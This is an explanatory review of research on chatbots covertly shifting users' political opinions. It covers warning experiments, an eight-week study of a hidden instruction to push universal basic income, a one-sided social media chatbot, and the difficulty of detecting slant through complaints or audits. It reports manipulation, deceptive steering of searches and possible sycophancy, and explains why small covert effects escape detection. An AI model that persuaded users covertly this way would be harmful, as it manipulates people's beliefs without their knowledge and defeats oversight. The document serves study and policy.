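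After the third reply, about half the participants saw a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. They could click to see the relevant phrase, the tactic and its possible aim. One participant in a pilot said the tags helped explain "the feeling that it was trying to push me".

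| Group | Average move towards the chatbot's aim, out of 100 | Rating of the advice as biased, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosures | 15.3 | 4.30 |
| DISARM | 3.3 | 5.55 |

Disclosures therefore reduced the shift by 78%, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Some people may have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had changed their minds just after learning that it was manipulating them. The same concern applies to Orchinik and Rand's warnings.

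The chatbot planned each reply before writing it, choosing a tactic and an aim where one applied. DISARM's interface showed users what was in that plan, so it did not have to detect manipulation from the text. Smith and colleagues had first tried to identify the tactics from the replies alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies, and their agreement ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model's agreement with them was only 0.01 to 0.11. Without access to the chatbot's plan, DISARM would need a much better way to detect manipulation from the text.

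Such an interface would be even harder to build for slant in balanced answers. A latent slant has no plan behind it that the interface could show. Flattery can be visible in a single sentence, but a tag reading "this answer gives landlords too much space" would depend on someone's view of how much space landlords deserve.

The experiment also doesn't show which part of DISARM worked. No group saw the opening notice without the tags, so the notice alone might have produced much of the effect. No group saw tags on an honest chatbot's replies either, so it is unclear whether DISARM helps people tell good advice from bad or makes them distrust anything with a tag.

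### Why some warnings work and others don't

| Researchers | What the message told people | Reduction in opinion change |
|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | The writing assistant is biased | None found |
| Gallegos and colleagues | An AI wrote the text | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | AI may be biased | None found |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | The AI is biased against your party | 23–28% |
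| Orchinik and Rand | AI can have motives to persuade (general warning only) | 46% |
| Smith and colleagues | This reply uses manipulation, and this is its hidden aim | 78% |

The percentages come from different tasks, so small differences between them mean little. But the messages that worked all identified a motive to persuade or a bias against the reader's side. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, in which people resist persuasion once they recognise what someone is trying to do. People told only that "AI may be biased" can't recognise a motive or tell which direction to correct for.

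The failure with autocomplete is harder to explain, because people learned that the tool was biased. Perhaps the warning was weak. Dolan describes it as explicit, but Science News compares it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes.

Another possible explanation is the task. When a chatbot argues with people, it is obviously an opponent, and people who see a warning can argue back. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the strongest message made participants write and argue more. With DISARM, people disputed the substance of the chatbot's claims in 28% of their messages. With autocomplete, people have nobody to argue with, because its words appear as the next part of their own sentence. If people's opinions follow from what they have written, a warning won't help much unless it changes what they write.

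The timing of warnings could matter too. Williams-Ceci suggests that they may need to appear alongside the suggestions, as DISARM's tags appeared alongside replies. But Orchinik and Rand's warning worked even though it appeared only once, before the conversation.

A balanced answer about rent caps shares something with both settings, because it comes from a chatbot that the user can question but doesn't look like an opponent's argument. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the model's arguments nearly always opposed the user's starting position, so people could see what they had to resist. Someone who reads the same warning before a balanced answer would know that the answer might favour a side, but not which one, so they could correct in the wrong direction. None of these experiments tested a warning on balanced answers.

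### Users' reports as evidence

If users could recognise slant, companies and regulators could find it by counting complaints. Fisher and colleagues' figure of 54% makes this look promising, but how useful it is depends on how many people would call a neutral chatbot biased. Suppose that share is 30%, and that 100 of every 1,000 users have a slanted chatbot. The number who report bias would be

slanted chatbot: 100 × 54% = 54
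neutral chatbot: 900 × 30% = 270.

Only 54 of the 324 reports, or 17%, would be about the slanted chatbot. A single report would therefore be weak evidence, but the rate of reports could be useful. With 400 users of each chatbot, the gap between reporting rates of 54% and 30% would be about 7 standard errors.

A subtler slant would produce a much smaller gap. If 32% of the slanted chatbot's users reported bias, compared with 30% for a neutral one, an experiment would need more than 8,000 users of each chatbot to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A company with millions of users could run that comparison between two versions of its chatbot, but the comparison would still miss a slant that nobody noticed.

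Reports of bias also depend on what people have heard. DiGiuseppe and Robison told Democrats about Altman's donation to Donald Trump's inaugural fund and Republicans about his donations to Democrats. Both details were true. Members of both parties became more likely to say ChatGPT was biased against them, although everyone talked to the same model. A news story about "woke AI" could also increase complaints without any change in the chatbot's answers.

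A lack of complaints isn't reassuring either. People who talked to Smith and colleagues' manipulative chatbot without DISARM rated their trust in its intentions at 5.0 out of 7 on average. Most of Williams-Ceci and colleagues' participants denied that the assistant had influenced them. Some may have been right, since an average shift doesn't show which individuals changed their minds.

Users' reports are more useful alongside a randomised experiment, because the experiment shows whether opinions shifted and the reports help to show whether the shift was covert. The order of the questions matters, because asking people whether a chatbot was biased may make them suspect that it was. Smith and colleagues asked people to rate how biased the assistant's advice was before asking them to describe in their own words what it was trying to achieve. Asking the open question first, and comparing the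 answers with those of people who used a neutral chatbot, would show how much of the suspicion came from the slant. People may also become better at spotting a slant with practice, which is one reason to ask them again after weeks of everyday use, as Velez and colleagues did.

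## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in everyday use

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the topic, so nearly everyone in the slanted group was exposed to the slant. An ordinary user might go months without asking a chatbot about feminism or defence spending. Velez and colleagues built a chatbot to find out what a hidden instruction does when people choose their own topics, and studied 3,160 registered voters who used it in the summer of 2026.

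### Three groups and one hidden instruction

The researchers emailed nearly five million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Those who signed up spent four weeks getting used to the chatbot and earned small payments for tasks such as planning a trip. The chatbot had web search and a voice mode, like well-known chatbots, and people could import a summary of their preferences from the one they already used. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2 unless the user switched to Claude Sonnet 5.

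In early August, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. Over the next eight weeks, everyone earned $4 for each week they had at least ten conversations.

| Group | People | Chatbot for eight weeks | Conversation in the final survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stealth | 1,422 | Had a hidden instruction on universal basic income | About autumn |
| Control | 1,106 | Ordinary | About autumn |
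| Single conversation | 632 | Ordinary | Openly persuasive, about universal basic income |

Universal basic income (UBI) is a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone. The researchers chose it because few Americans have settled views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about jobs, money and automation. AI companies also have some interest in the policy. Sam Altman of OpenAI chairs a non-profit that has studied its effects.

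The hidden instruction made the chatbot argue against whatever view of UBI the person had stated beforehand. If a conversation touched on work, taxes or poverty, the chatbot was to mention UBI as one idea under discussion and add a sentence or two for or against it, as "a natural continuation, not a lecture". It could do this only once per conversation, and not at all if there was no opening. Another model checked each mention, and the software deleted a closing paragraph if the mention seemed forced.

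This differs from a slanted answer about rent caps because the user hasn't asked about the policy. But some of the mentions were structured like balanced answers. Those against UBI often began with its benefits and then raised doubts, while those in favour often left out the drawbacks.

### How seldom the chatbot could use it

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to have at least one conversation that mentioned UBI. After five weeks, only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for users in all three groups. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had had such a conversation. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

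The stealth group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each, and the chatbot mentioned UBI in about 3.4% of them. If those mentions had fallen on people at random, the share who saw at least one would have been

1 − (1 − 0.034)⁶⁵ ≈ 89%.

The actual figure of 60% means that the mentions were bunched, presumably among people who often talked about work and money.

Many mentions also did not argue for a side. According to a classifier, only 44% of the stealth group had a conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks. The sentences that named UBI totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive conversation.

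The models could persuade people. In a separate experiment with 1,000 participants, a single conversation about UBI moved opinions by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude, compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic.

### A small effect and a large one

The final survey asked three questions about UBI, including one on payments of $1,500 a month. The stealth group's answers were 0.034 SD (about 0.05 points on a five-point scale) closer to the chatbot's side than those of the other two groups, which had both used the ordinary chatbot until then. The one open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 SD, or 0.49 points.

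Velez and colleagues also treated the $1,500 question as a ballot measure, counting only supporters as yes votes. By that count, eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved 1% of votes and the open conversation moved 21%. The 95% confidence interval for the stealth figure runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no change in votes or with a change large enough to decide many elections.

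The stealth effect is certainly small and could be zero. The main result is only just significant. The researchers had preregistered a one-sided test, which checks only for movement towards the chatbot's side, and it gave p = 0.025. A two-sided test would give almost exactly 0.05. None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect, and their estimates fell on both sides of zero, though most of those surveys came before the changes that increased exposure.

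The difference in timing complicates the tenfold comparison with the open conversation. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterwards, whereas someone in the stealth group might have last read about UBI in August and answered the survey at the end of September. The stealth effect was 0.099 SD among the 24% of respondents who had an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 SD among those who had one in the previous week.

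The researchers warn against reading these two figures as causal, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in. Still, a fading effect would produce this pattern. A second survey four weeks later would have measured how much of the open conversation's 0.36 SD effect remained, but the researchers cancelled it because the stealth effect was so small.

### The effect on people the chatbot reached

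The figure of 0.034 SD averages over everyone in the stealth group, including people who never read a word about UBI. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who had had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If it had no effect on anyone else, then the effect on the people it reached was

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The interval around this estimate runs from 0 to about 0.14. The calculation assumes that mentions too hedged to count as arguments changed nobody's mind. If they did change some minds, 0.07 is too high for the conversations counted as containing arguments.

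So rarity accounts for only part of the gap, since even people who received the argument moved only about a fifth as far as those who had the open conversation. Delay and brevity could explain much of the rest. By the same calculation, people who had an opening in the last 24 hours moved 0.14 SD, two fifths of the effect of the open conversation, after passages about a quarter as long. These figures are too rough to compare the effects word for word, but they give little reason to think that a hidden argument is weaker than an open one of the same length.

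Velez and colleagues report further evidence that the arguments did little to change opinions. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks with the hidden instruction in place, to predict who would give the chatbot the most opportunities to persuade them. People in the top third of these predictions went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions shifted no more than the bottom third's.

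However, the test was too weak to show that repetition makes no difference. If every persuasive conversation had contributed equally to the overall effect, the expected gap between the highest and lowest thirds would be

(0.034 ÷ 1.2) × (1.87 − 0.78) ≈ 0.03 SD.

Each third had about 850 people, so the standard error of that gap would be roughly 0.044 SD. A real difference of 0.03 SD would usually go undetected.

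### How small an effect the study could detect

The final survey had 1,154 respondents from the stealth group and 1,412 from the other two. With nothing but their final answers, the standard error of the difference would have been

√(1 ÷ 1,154 + 1 ÷ 1,412) ≈ 0.040 SD,

which is larger than the effect itself. But the researchers had asked people about UBI several times before the hidden instruction began. Most of the variation in final opinions was already there in those earlier answers, and adjusting for it cut the standard error to 0.018. To get the same precision from final answers alone, they would have needed about five times as many people.

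A study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect that is 2.8 times its standard error. Here, that is

2.8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.05 SD.

A true effect of 0.034 SD is below that limit. Even the more lenient one-sided test would miss it about 40% of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 5,600 respondents with earlier answers on record, or about 27,000 without them. A large chatbot company could easily find that many people, but few outside researchers could.

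### Why nobody can diagnose one user

Opinions fluctuate without any help from a chatbot. In the control group of the voice study by Frantzi and colleagues, the two answers each person gave correlated at 0.94, which is very high. If both sets of answers have an SD of 1, the spread of the changes between them is

√(2 × (1 − 0.94)) ≈ 0.35 SD.

So the ordinary change from one of a user's answers to the next is about ten times the size of the stealth effect. A rise of 0.35 SD in a user's support for UBI would be unremarkable, and the chatbot's expected contribution would be a tenth of that.

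Even this is optimistic, because those people answered twice in one session. Over eight weeks, the news, arguments with relatives or a lost job can also change people's opinions. The adjustment for earlier answers gives an idea of how much variation this adds. It cut the standard error to 0.018 ÷ 0.040 = 45% of its original size, so people's final answers still varied by about 0.45 SD, or 13 times the effect, around the best prediction from everything the researchers knew about them.

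Suppose an investigator has the opinions of two people before and after the eight weeks, and knows that one of them had the stealth chatbot. The investigator guesses that it was the one who moved further towards the chatbot's side. Using the smaller spread of 0.35 SD, and assuming the chatbot moved everyone equally, the chance of guessing correctly is

Φ(0.034 ÷ (0.35 × √2)) ≈ 53%.

For the open conversation, it would be about 77%, which is better but still wrong nearly a quarter of the time.

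A longer questionnaire would reduce careless errors. It could show that someone really does support UBI more than in July, but not whether their support would have grown anyway. An average shift of 0.05 points could also mean that one person in 20 moved by a full point and the other 19 didn't move. Plenty of people with the ordinary chatbot moved by a full point too, so there would be no way to identify the person the chatbot had persuaded.

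### What people noticed

The stealth group gave slightly higher ratings than the control group for how biased the chatbot felt (by 0.120 SD) and how much it seemed to be trying to persuade them (by 0.128 SD). Both differences are a little over a tenth of a point on a five-point scale and barely significant after correction for the number of questions (p = 0.049). The open conversation raised the same ratings by 1.28 and 1.55 SD.

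Ratings of bias therefore rose more than three times as much as opinions shifted. In this experiment, asking people about the chatbot could reveal the hidden instruction at least as well as asking them about UBI, if someone compared the answers with a control group's.

A slanted answer to a question about UBI would probably show up even less in the ratings, because someone who asks about UBI expects to read about it. Someone who asks for help with a budget and gets two sentences on UBI may well wonder why they are there. Participants had also learned from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, which ordinary users don't expect.

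The stealth group was also less willing to recommend the chatbot or keep using it, by 0.113 SD on each question. Velez and colleagues take this as a sign that a company would lose users through covert persuasion. But the stealth group didn't clearly use the chatbot less during the eight weeks. They sent an average of four fewer messages than the others, with an interval from 14.5 fewer to 6.5 more. They also trusted the chatbot about as much as the others did.

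### A slanted and a balanced account of social media

A side experiment in July comes closer to reading a slanted answer. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned each of the 4,423 people who had enrolled to one of two hidden chatbot instructions, which applied only when social media came up. They paid these people to discuss social media with the chatbot.

Under one instruction, the model argued that social media is good for mental health. It used the best evidence of benefits, steered web searches towards favourable sources and did not disclose its lean. It did not bring up harms, and if the user did, it acknowledged the point briefly and returned to the benefits. The other instruction was to give benefits and harms roughly equal weight, without a verdict.

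Both groups discussed the same topic with the same models, and neither chatbot announced a position, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of the slant. Most experiments on chatbots and opinion lack this comparison. The difference was 0.168 SD towards the favourable view, about five times the effect of the main test and nearly half that of the open conversation. Three weeks later, after the researchers had removed both instructions, it was still 0.101 SD.

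| Time of survey | Difference between the groups (SD) |
|---|---|
| While the instructions were active | 0.17 |
| 3 weeks later | 0.10 |
| 5 to 8 weeks later | 0.06 to 0.08 |
| About 9 weeks later | 0.03 |

Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.04, so some effect may have remained at nine weeks. The overall decline is too large to be due to chance.

Answers to individual questions suggest that the favourable chatbot shifted opinions by leaving out the harms of social media. Agreement that too much social media harms young people's mental health was 0.18 SD lower in the group with the favourable chatbot, and agreement that scientists consider it harmful was 0.19 SD lower. The groups differed little on whether social media helps people stay connected, which makes sense because both sets of instructions covered the benefits of connection, while only the balanced set covered the harms.

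The change in the belief about scientists also lasted best. The belief was still about 0.1 SD lower eight weeks later, when the effect on most other questions was no longer detectable. A reader may forget an answer's arguments but keep the impression that experts aren't worried.

Velez and colleagues treat the side experiment mainly as a check that their kind of instruction could persuade people once a conversation took place, but its result is arguably the more informative of the two about slanted answers. If a chatbot answered questions about rent caps by discussing only the landlords, the effect on the people who asked might be nearer to 0.17 SD than to 0.03 SD.

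A balanced answer should have a weaker effect, though, because it would at least mention the other side, whereas the favourable chatbot kept to one. People were also paid to have the conversation and may have talked for longer than they would have by choice. The researchers did not register the experiment in advance, and about a third of the people they assigned did not answer the first survey, although response rates were similar in the two groups. The ratings of bias came only in September, so the experiment can't show whether people noticed the slant.

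A large effect on those who ask can still be a tiny effect on users as a whole. If 5% of users discussed social media with the slanted chatbot, the average shift over all of them would be

0.168 × 5% ≈ 0.008 SD,

far too small for the main experiment to detect. The size of the problem therefore depends on how often people raise contested subjects.

### How often people discuss politics with chatbots

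The most detailed figures are for Claude. Anthropic analysed a sample of 250,000 US conversations in September 2026 and found that about 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were about elections or voting. The figure for requests for voting advice is 0.01%, or 25 conversations, but this may be too high, because EconoTimes' *Claude Will Add State-Based Voting Answers and Official Results* (2026) reports that 0.01% is the upper end of the company's 95% confidence interval.

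Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of US conversations on Election Day were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share.

| Period | What the count includes | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April and May 2026 | Mainly about politics or public records | About 0.5% |
| 21–27 September 2026 | About elections or voting | 0.51% |
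| 21–27 September 2026 | Touch on politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| Election Day 2026 | About elections or voting | Over 5% |
| Election Day 2026 | Touch on politics, broadly defined | About 10% |

The spring figure comes from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of data that the company released. It also found that only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, and the political share rose by about 20% in states that held primaries in May. For the 2024 presidential election, Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* (2024) reported a peak of just over 1% of use across all its products, which isn't directly comparable with the later figures.

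Most of the gap between 0.5% and 5.75% comes from different definitions. In the spring data, each conversation has one main topic, so a student's essay on rent caps would probably count as homework. The broader September count would include it. The broader count is more relevant to slanted answers, because the slant would carry over into the essay however the conversation was labeled.

Velez and colleagues cite the September figures as evidence that chatbots have few chances to persuade anyone about politics. That is a fair conclusion about a campaign for one policy or candidate, since immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations on their platform and abortion in 0.04%. A chatbot with a slant on many topics has more chances to persuade. If 5.75% of conversations touch on politics or policy, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one of these about every 12 days, although in practice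 some users would have many and others none.

They also argue that the people who bring up politics are probably the most engaged, and so the hardest to persuade. This may not be true for every question. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to want help deciding in judicial races and on ballot measures, which even people who follow national politics closely may know almost nothing about. Emphasis should matter most in those cases. All these figures describe Claude's users, and people who use ChatGPT or read AI summaries in search results may behave differently.

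### Limitations in both directions

Some features of the main experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in real life. The researchers picked a policy on which opinions should be easy to change, paid people to keep using the chatbot and nudged them towards economic topics. They expect a smaller effect on a polarised issue or in a high-profile election. The participants were also more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

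Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The researchers kept the instruction deliberately restrained and didn't train the models to persuade, though such training has made models more persuasive in other experiments. In the main test, they also didn't slant the sources that the chatbot retrieved. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand and knew they were in a study, whereas many users have used a product they trust for years.

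Velez and colleagues reason that a company could get a larger effect only by raising political topics more often or arguing harder, and that either would be easier to notice. Automated monitoring for changes in a model's output is also cheap. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) puts the cost of hourly checks at about $0.52 a year for each model service.

This reasoning is persuasive when the chatbot has to bring up the subject itself. It is much weaker when the user asks about the subject and gets a slanted answer, because the user sees nothing out of place. Velez and colleagues point out that a general lean to the left or right would affect many answers, giving auditors more chances to find it. But auditors would still need a reference point to judge whether the answers were slanted.

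A more direct test would give people one of two chatbots for several months. Both would present two sides, but one would give more space and firmer wording to the same side each time. If one user in ten asked about a given topic and the effect on them were as large as 0.168 SD, the average shift across all users would be about 0.017 SD, and detecting it would take around 23,000 people even with earlier answers on record. If the researchers compared only the people who asked, about 230 of them would be enough to detect an effect of 0.168 SD. The two groups of askers should still be alike, because someone's first question about rent caps, for example, comes before they have read a slanted answer on the subject.

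## Deciding when a shift in opinion is improper

Even a perfect experiment would measure only how far a chatbot moved people, not whether the shift was improper. Suppose users of one chatbot end up five points less favourable to rent caps than users of another. The same gap could arise because they learned that construction fell in some cities that capped rents, or because they never read the best argument for the tenants.

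Evaluators need a standard for telling acceptable shifts in opinion from improper ones, because treating every shift as a fault could do harm. In the Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, researchers who measure chatbots' influence point out that rewarding models for leaving opinions alone might stop people from changing their minds even when they want to. However, none of the candidate standards works in every case.

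### Equal space and equal treatment

Giving each side equal space is the easiest standard to check, because anyone can count words without deciding who is right. It also seems fair when a dispute is mostly about values, such as whether a landlord's property rights matter more than a tenant's wish to stay, because neither side has a better claim to the space.

Equal space can favour one side. Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) note in *Balance as bias* that new and complex ideas take longer to explain than familiar ones, so equal time helps whoever is arguing for a familiar idea. Equal space is a bigger problem on questions where one side has much better evidence.

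In principle, a chatbot can treat matched topics equally and still give unequal answers, as long as it applies the same rules to both sides. But the two prompts in a paired-prompt test often differ in the evidence behind them as well as in their politics, and the score can't show which differences in the answers are fair.

To test whether a chatbot judges evidence evenly, auditors could give it two invented studies of rent caps with identical methods and opposite findings. If the chatbot questions the methods only when the study favours tenants, differences in the studies' quality can't be the reason. This test would not detect whether a chatbot mostly mentions studies that favour one side. Uneven scrutiny may also be proper if earlier studies all contradicted the finding that the chatbot questioned.

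### False balance

False balance means presenting two sides as comparable when the evidence heavily favours one. Boykoff and Boykoff looked for it in stories about global warming that four leading US newspapers published from 1988 to 2002. Of the 340 sampled stories that dealt with the human contribution to warming, 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute and the view that natural variation explains everything. Another 35% mentioned both views but emphasised the human contribution, the emphasis closest to the scientific consensus.

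Newspapers have since improved. In *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat?*, McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021) classified 2,662 relevant articles published between 2005 and 2019 in 17 newspapers from five countries. They judged 90% accurate and found false balance in 150 (about 6%). The two samples aren't strictly comparable, since the later one includes letters and editorials, but the change suggests that writers can learn to avoid false balance.

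Boykoff and Boykoff also compared coverage of climate policy with what they described as a consensus for immediate, mandatory action. Inkstain (2008), a blog, accepts that the newspapers had a false balance problem, but criticises the paper for mixing what the science says with what ought to be done. Most contested questions have both parts. Whether rent caps reduce construction is a matter of evidence, while whether to accept less construction so that current tenants can stay is partly a matter of values. A fair answer could favour one side on the evidence and give both sides equal space on the values, so a word count for the whole answer wouldn't show whether it was fair.

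False balance can mislead people even when they can see the correct figures. In *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, Koehler (2016) showed 393 Americans how a panel of leading economists had responded to one of four statements.

| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax cuts emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars | 93% | 5% | 2% |
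| Letting taxi fares rise with demand benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Automation is a central reason why US wages have stagnated | 40% | 35% | 24% |
| A higher federal minimum wage would make it noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% |

Some participants also read one comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. On the first two statements, these participants saw less agreement among the economists than participants who were shown only the percentages. They were also less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy. On the last two statements, the comments made little difference. Three similar experiments with film critics' reviews found effects of 0.29 to 0.59 SD. So a chatbot that writes "most economists agree" above two equal paragraphs may still leave readers thinking economists are divided.

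Koehler asked people what they thought the experts believed, not what they themselves believed. That question has a right answer, which suggests judging chatbots partly by whether users' factual beliefs became less accurate. In Velez and colleagues' experiment on social media, users of the favourable chatbot became less likely to agree that scientists consider too much social media harmful. A survey of scientists could show whether this change made users' beliefs less accurate. If it did, the shift would be hard to defend, whatever people ought to think about social media. But like fact-checking, this standard would miss a slanted answer that gave nobody a false belief.

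### Agreement with a reference text

Shu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's summaries with Wikipedia. A reference text like this is public and doesn't change during the experiment, so critics can read it and object to particular sentences. People with different views may also have edited it, which makes it easier to defend as neutral than a text by one researcher.

However, the Wikipedia text may itself be slanted. If a fair account would have left readers 0.05 points more liberal than Wikipedia did, half of the 0.10-point effect of GPT-4o's summaries would come from Wikipedia's slant.

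Researchers could ask supporters and opponents of rent caps to agree on a text before the experiment. It would then be harder for either side to dismiss the text just because they disliked the result. The two sides might still leave out an option that neither wants, such as public housing, and researchers would have to repeat the process for every topic.

### Agreement with informed deliberation

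In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing material, and have them discuss the issues in small groups and question competing experts. Then they survey the same people again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s to find out what the public would think if it had the time and information to consider an issue properly. It is an attractive standard because people who disagree about rent caps could still agree that this is a fair way to change someone's mind.

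*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) compared chatbots' influence with the results of four US deliberative polls from 2019 to 2023. It used 65 proposals from these polls, of which 29 were about taxes, benefits, energy and voting, and 36 were about how chatbots should behave.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans and randomly assigned each to one of 12 topics and one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. About three quarters discussed their topic with the model, while the control group talked to it about travel. According to the supplement to *DeliberationBench*, the only instruction given to the models discussing policy was not to reveal their name or company. Participants could open with a suggested message asking the chatbot to be a "discussion partner". The conversations lasted ten minutes on average.

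On a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers changed by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the proposals about chatbots. These averages ignore direction and compare each person's answers only with their own earlier ones, so they include some random changes. Views still shifted significantly more than in the control group. About 44% of people said the conversation had changed their views, so much of the influence may not have been covert.

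For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change in opinion after talking to a chatbot with the average change in the deliberative poll. The two were positively correlated for both the political proposals (p = 0.02) and those about chatbots (p = 0.01), so proposals that gained support when citizens deliberated also tended to do better when people talked to a chatbot. The correlation remained significant within groups defined by party or initial opinion.

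The control group showed no significant correlation (p = 0.46 and 0.26), which suggests that the match came from discussing the topic. However, the control group was only about a third as large, so its averages were noisier, which weakens the comparison. A significant result in one group but not the other also doesn't establish that the groups differ.

A correlation can also miss a consistent slant. Take three left-wing proposals:

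| Proposal | Change in support after deliberation | Change after talking to the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1.0 | −0.1 |
| B | 0.0 | +0.4 |
| C | +1.0 | +0.9 |

Here, the chatbot's effect is always 0.4 points plus half the effect of deliberation, so the correlation is 1. But deliberation left average support unchanged, while the chatbot moved people an average of 0.4 points to the left. A stricter benchmark would also include the average gap between the two columns.

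Opinions also spread out after the chatbot conversations. The standard deviation of people's answers rose by 0.11 points on the political proposals and 0.10 on the others, but fell by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was significant on its own but not compared with the control group (p = 0.07). The gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls and hardly changed with the chatbots (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy as a possible reason but did not test it. A chatbot could therefore shift the average opinion as much as deliberation does while doing much less to bring people's opinions closer together.

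They also warn that a match with a deliberative poll doesn't prove the influence was proper, because chatbots might change people's minds in quite different ways. If deliberation lowers support for rent caps, for example, a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against them could produce much the same shift. For similar reasons, they advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results. A mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong either, because a chatbot might supply better information than the poll's participants had.

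The polls also have limits. All the participants were American. Experts choose what goes into the briefing material, so any slant in it would carry over into the benchmark. Polls also go out of date, and Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration partly because the relevant information had changed.

Shifts on the proposals about chatbots are harder to judge because the companies have a commercial interest in some of these proposals, such as whether chatbots should use people's past conversations. The control group shows that merely talking to a chatbot doesn't explain the shifts, but it can't show whether the chatbots argued in their makers' interests. Hewitt and colleagues say that a departure from the polls would be especially worrying if it benefited the company that made the model.

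The six models' effects on opinion did not differ significantly overall, even though people rated GPT-5 as less accurate, compelling and enjoyable than most of the others. The models may all be fairly neutral or may share a slant, so comparing them with one another can't replace an outside standard.

### Whether people endorse the change

Users could also judge their own changes of mind, with a shift counting as acceptable if they still endorse it once they know how it came about. This respects people's right to form their own opinions and leaves room for learning. Someone who turned against rent caps after reading good studies has no reason to reconsider, but would have one if they found out that the chatbot had left out the tenants' studies.

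The difficulty is that people make this judgement after the chatbot has influenced them. If it has turned them against rent caps, they will probably think the arguments against caps are good. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues told people immediately after they had used a writing assistant that it was biased, their opinions didn't shift back. They may have endorsed the change, been unable to undo it, or not believed it had happened. People who are told that a chatbot manipulated them may also make the opposite mistake and reject a change they had good reasons for.

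An experiment could avoid some of these problems. Researchers would give one group a slanted chatbot and another a fair one, then measure support for rent caps. They would then explain to everyone how the answers were written, show both groups the arguments that the slanted answers left out, and measure support again. If support was 45 in the slanted group and 50 in the fair group before the explanation, and 49 and 50 after it, four of the five points of difference depended on the omission. The remaining point would be harder to interpret. If the slant is latent, though, nobody may know what the answers left out, so nobody could give users the explanation that this standard requires.

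### Hidden influence and faulty reasoning

Philosophers have tried to explain what makes influence wrong in itself, regardless of which way it moves people. In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe manipulation as hidden influence that targets and exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. An operator that secretly tells its chatbot to play down the tenants' case, knowing that few users will check, comes close to this description. A latent slant is just as hidden, but no one is using it to target users.

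The idea that manipulation bypasses a person's judgement fits a subliminal image better than a balanced answer, because someone who reads arguments about rent caps and weighs them is reasoning, even if the arguments are poorly selected. The philosopher Robert Noggle prefers a different account, in which manipulators try to get people to make some kind of mistake, for example in what they believe or pay attention to. A slanted answer can lead to a mistake, such as thinking that the tenants have no good studies, but when the slant is latent, nobody is trying to cause that mistake.

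On these accounts, a company that doesn't know its chatbot is slanted is probably not manipulating anyone. Its excuse becomes much weaker if it learns of the slant from an audit and decides to leave it in place.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Hewitt and colleagues cite two sets of rules that give these questions legal weight, one in the EU and one in the United States. The European rule is Article 5 of the AI Act, which bans harmful manipulation and deception by AI systems. The ban took effect in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The amendments that the European Parliament approved in June 2026 keep the law's main provisions, according to its *AI Act* (2026) announcement. The ban on manipulation remains, and the amendments add a ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent, which applies from December 2026.

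The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). Breaches of Article 5 can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how it interprets the ban. They aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* sets out the conditions in the guidelines, all of which a case must meet:

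| Condition | A slanted answer on rent caps |
|---|---|
| Someone markets, supplies or uses the AI system | Meets it |
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Unclear, because readers can see every word but not what is missing |
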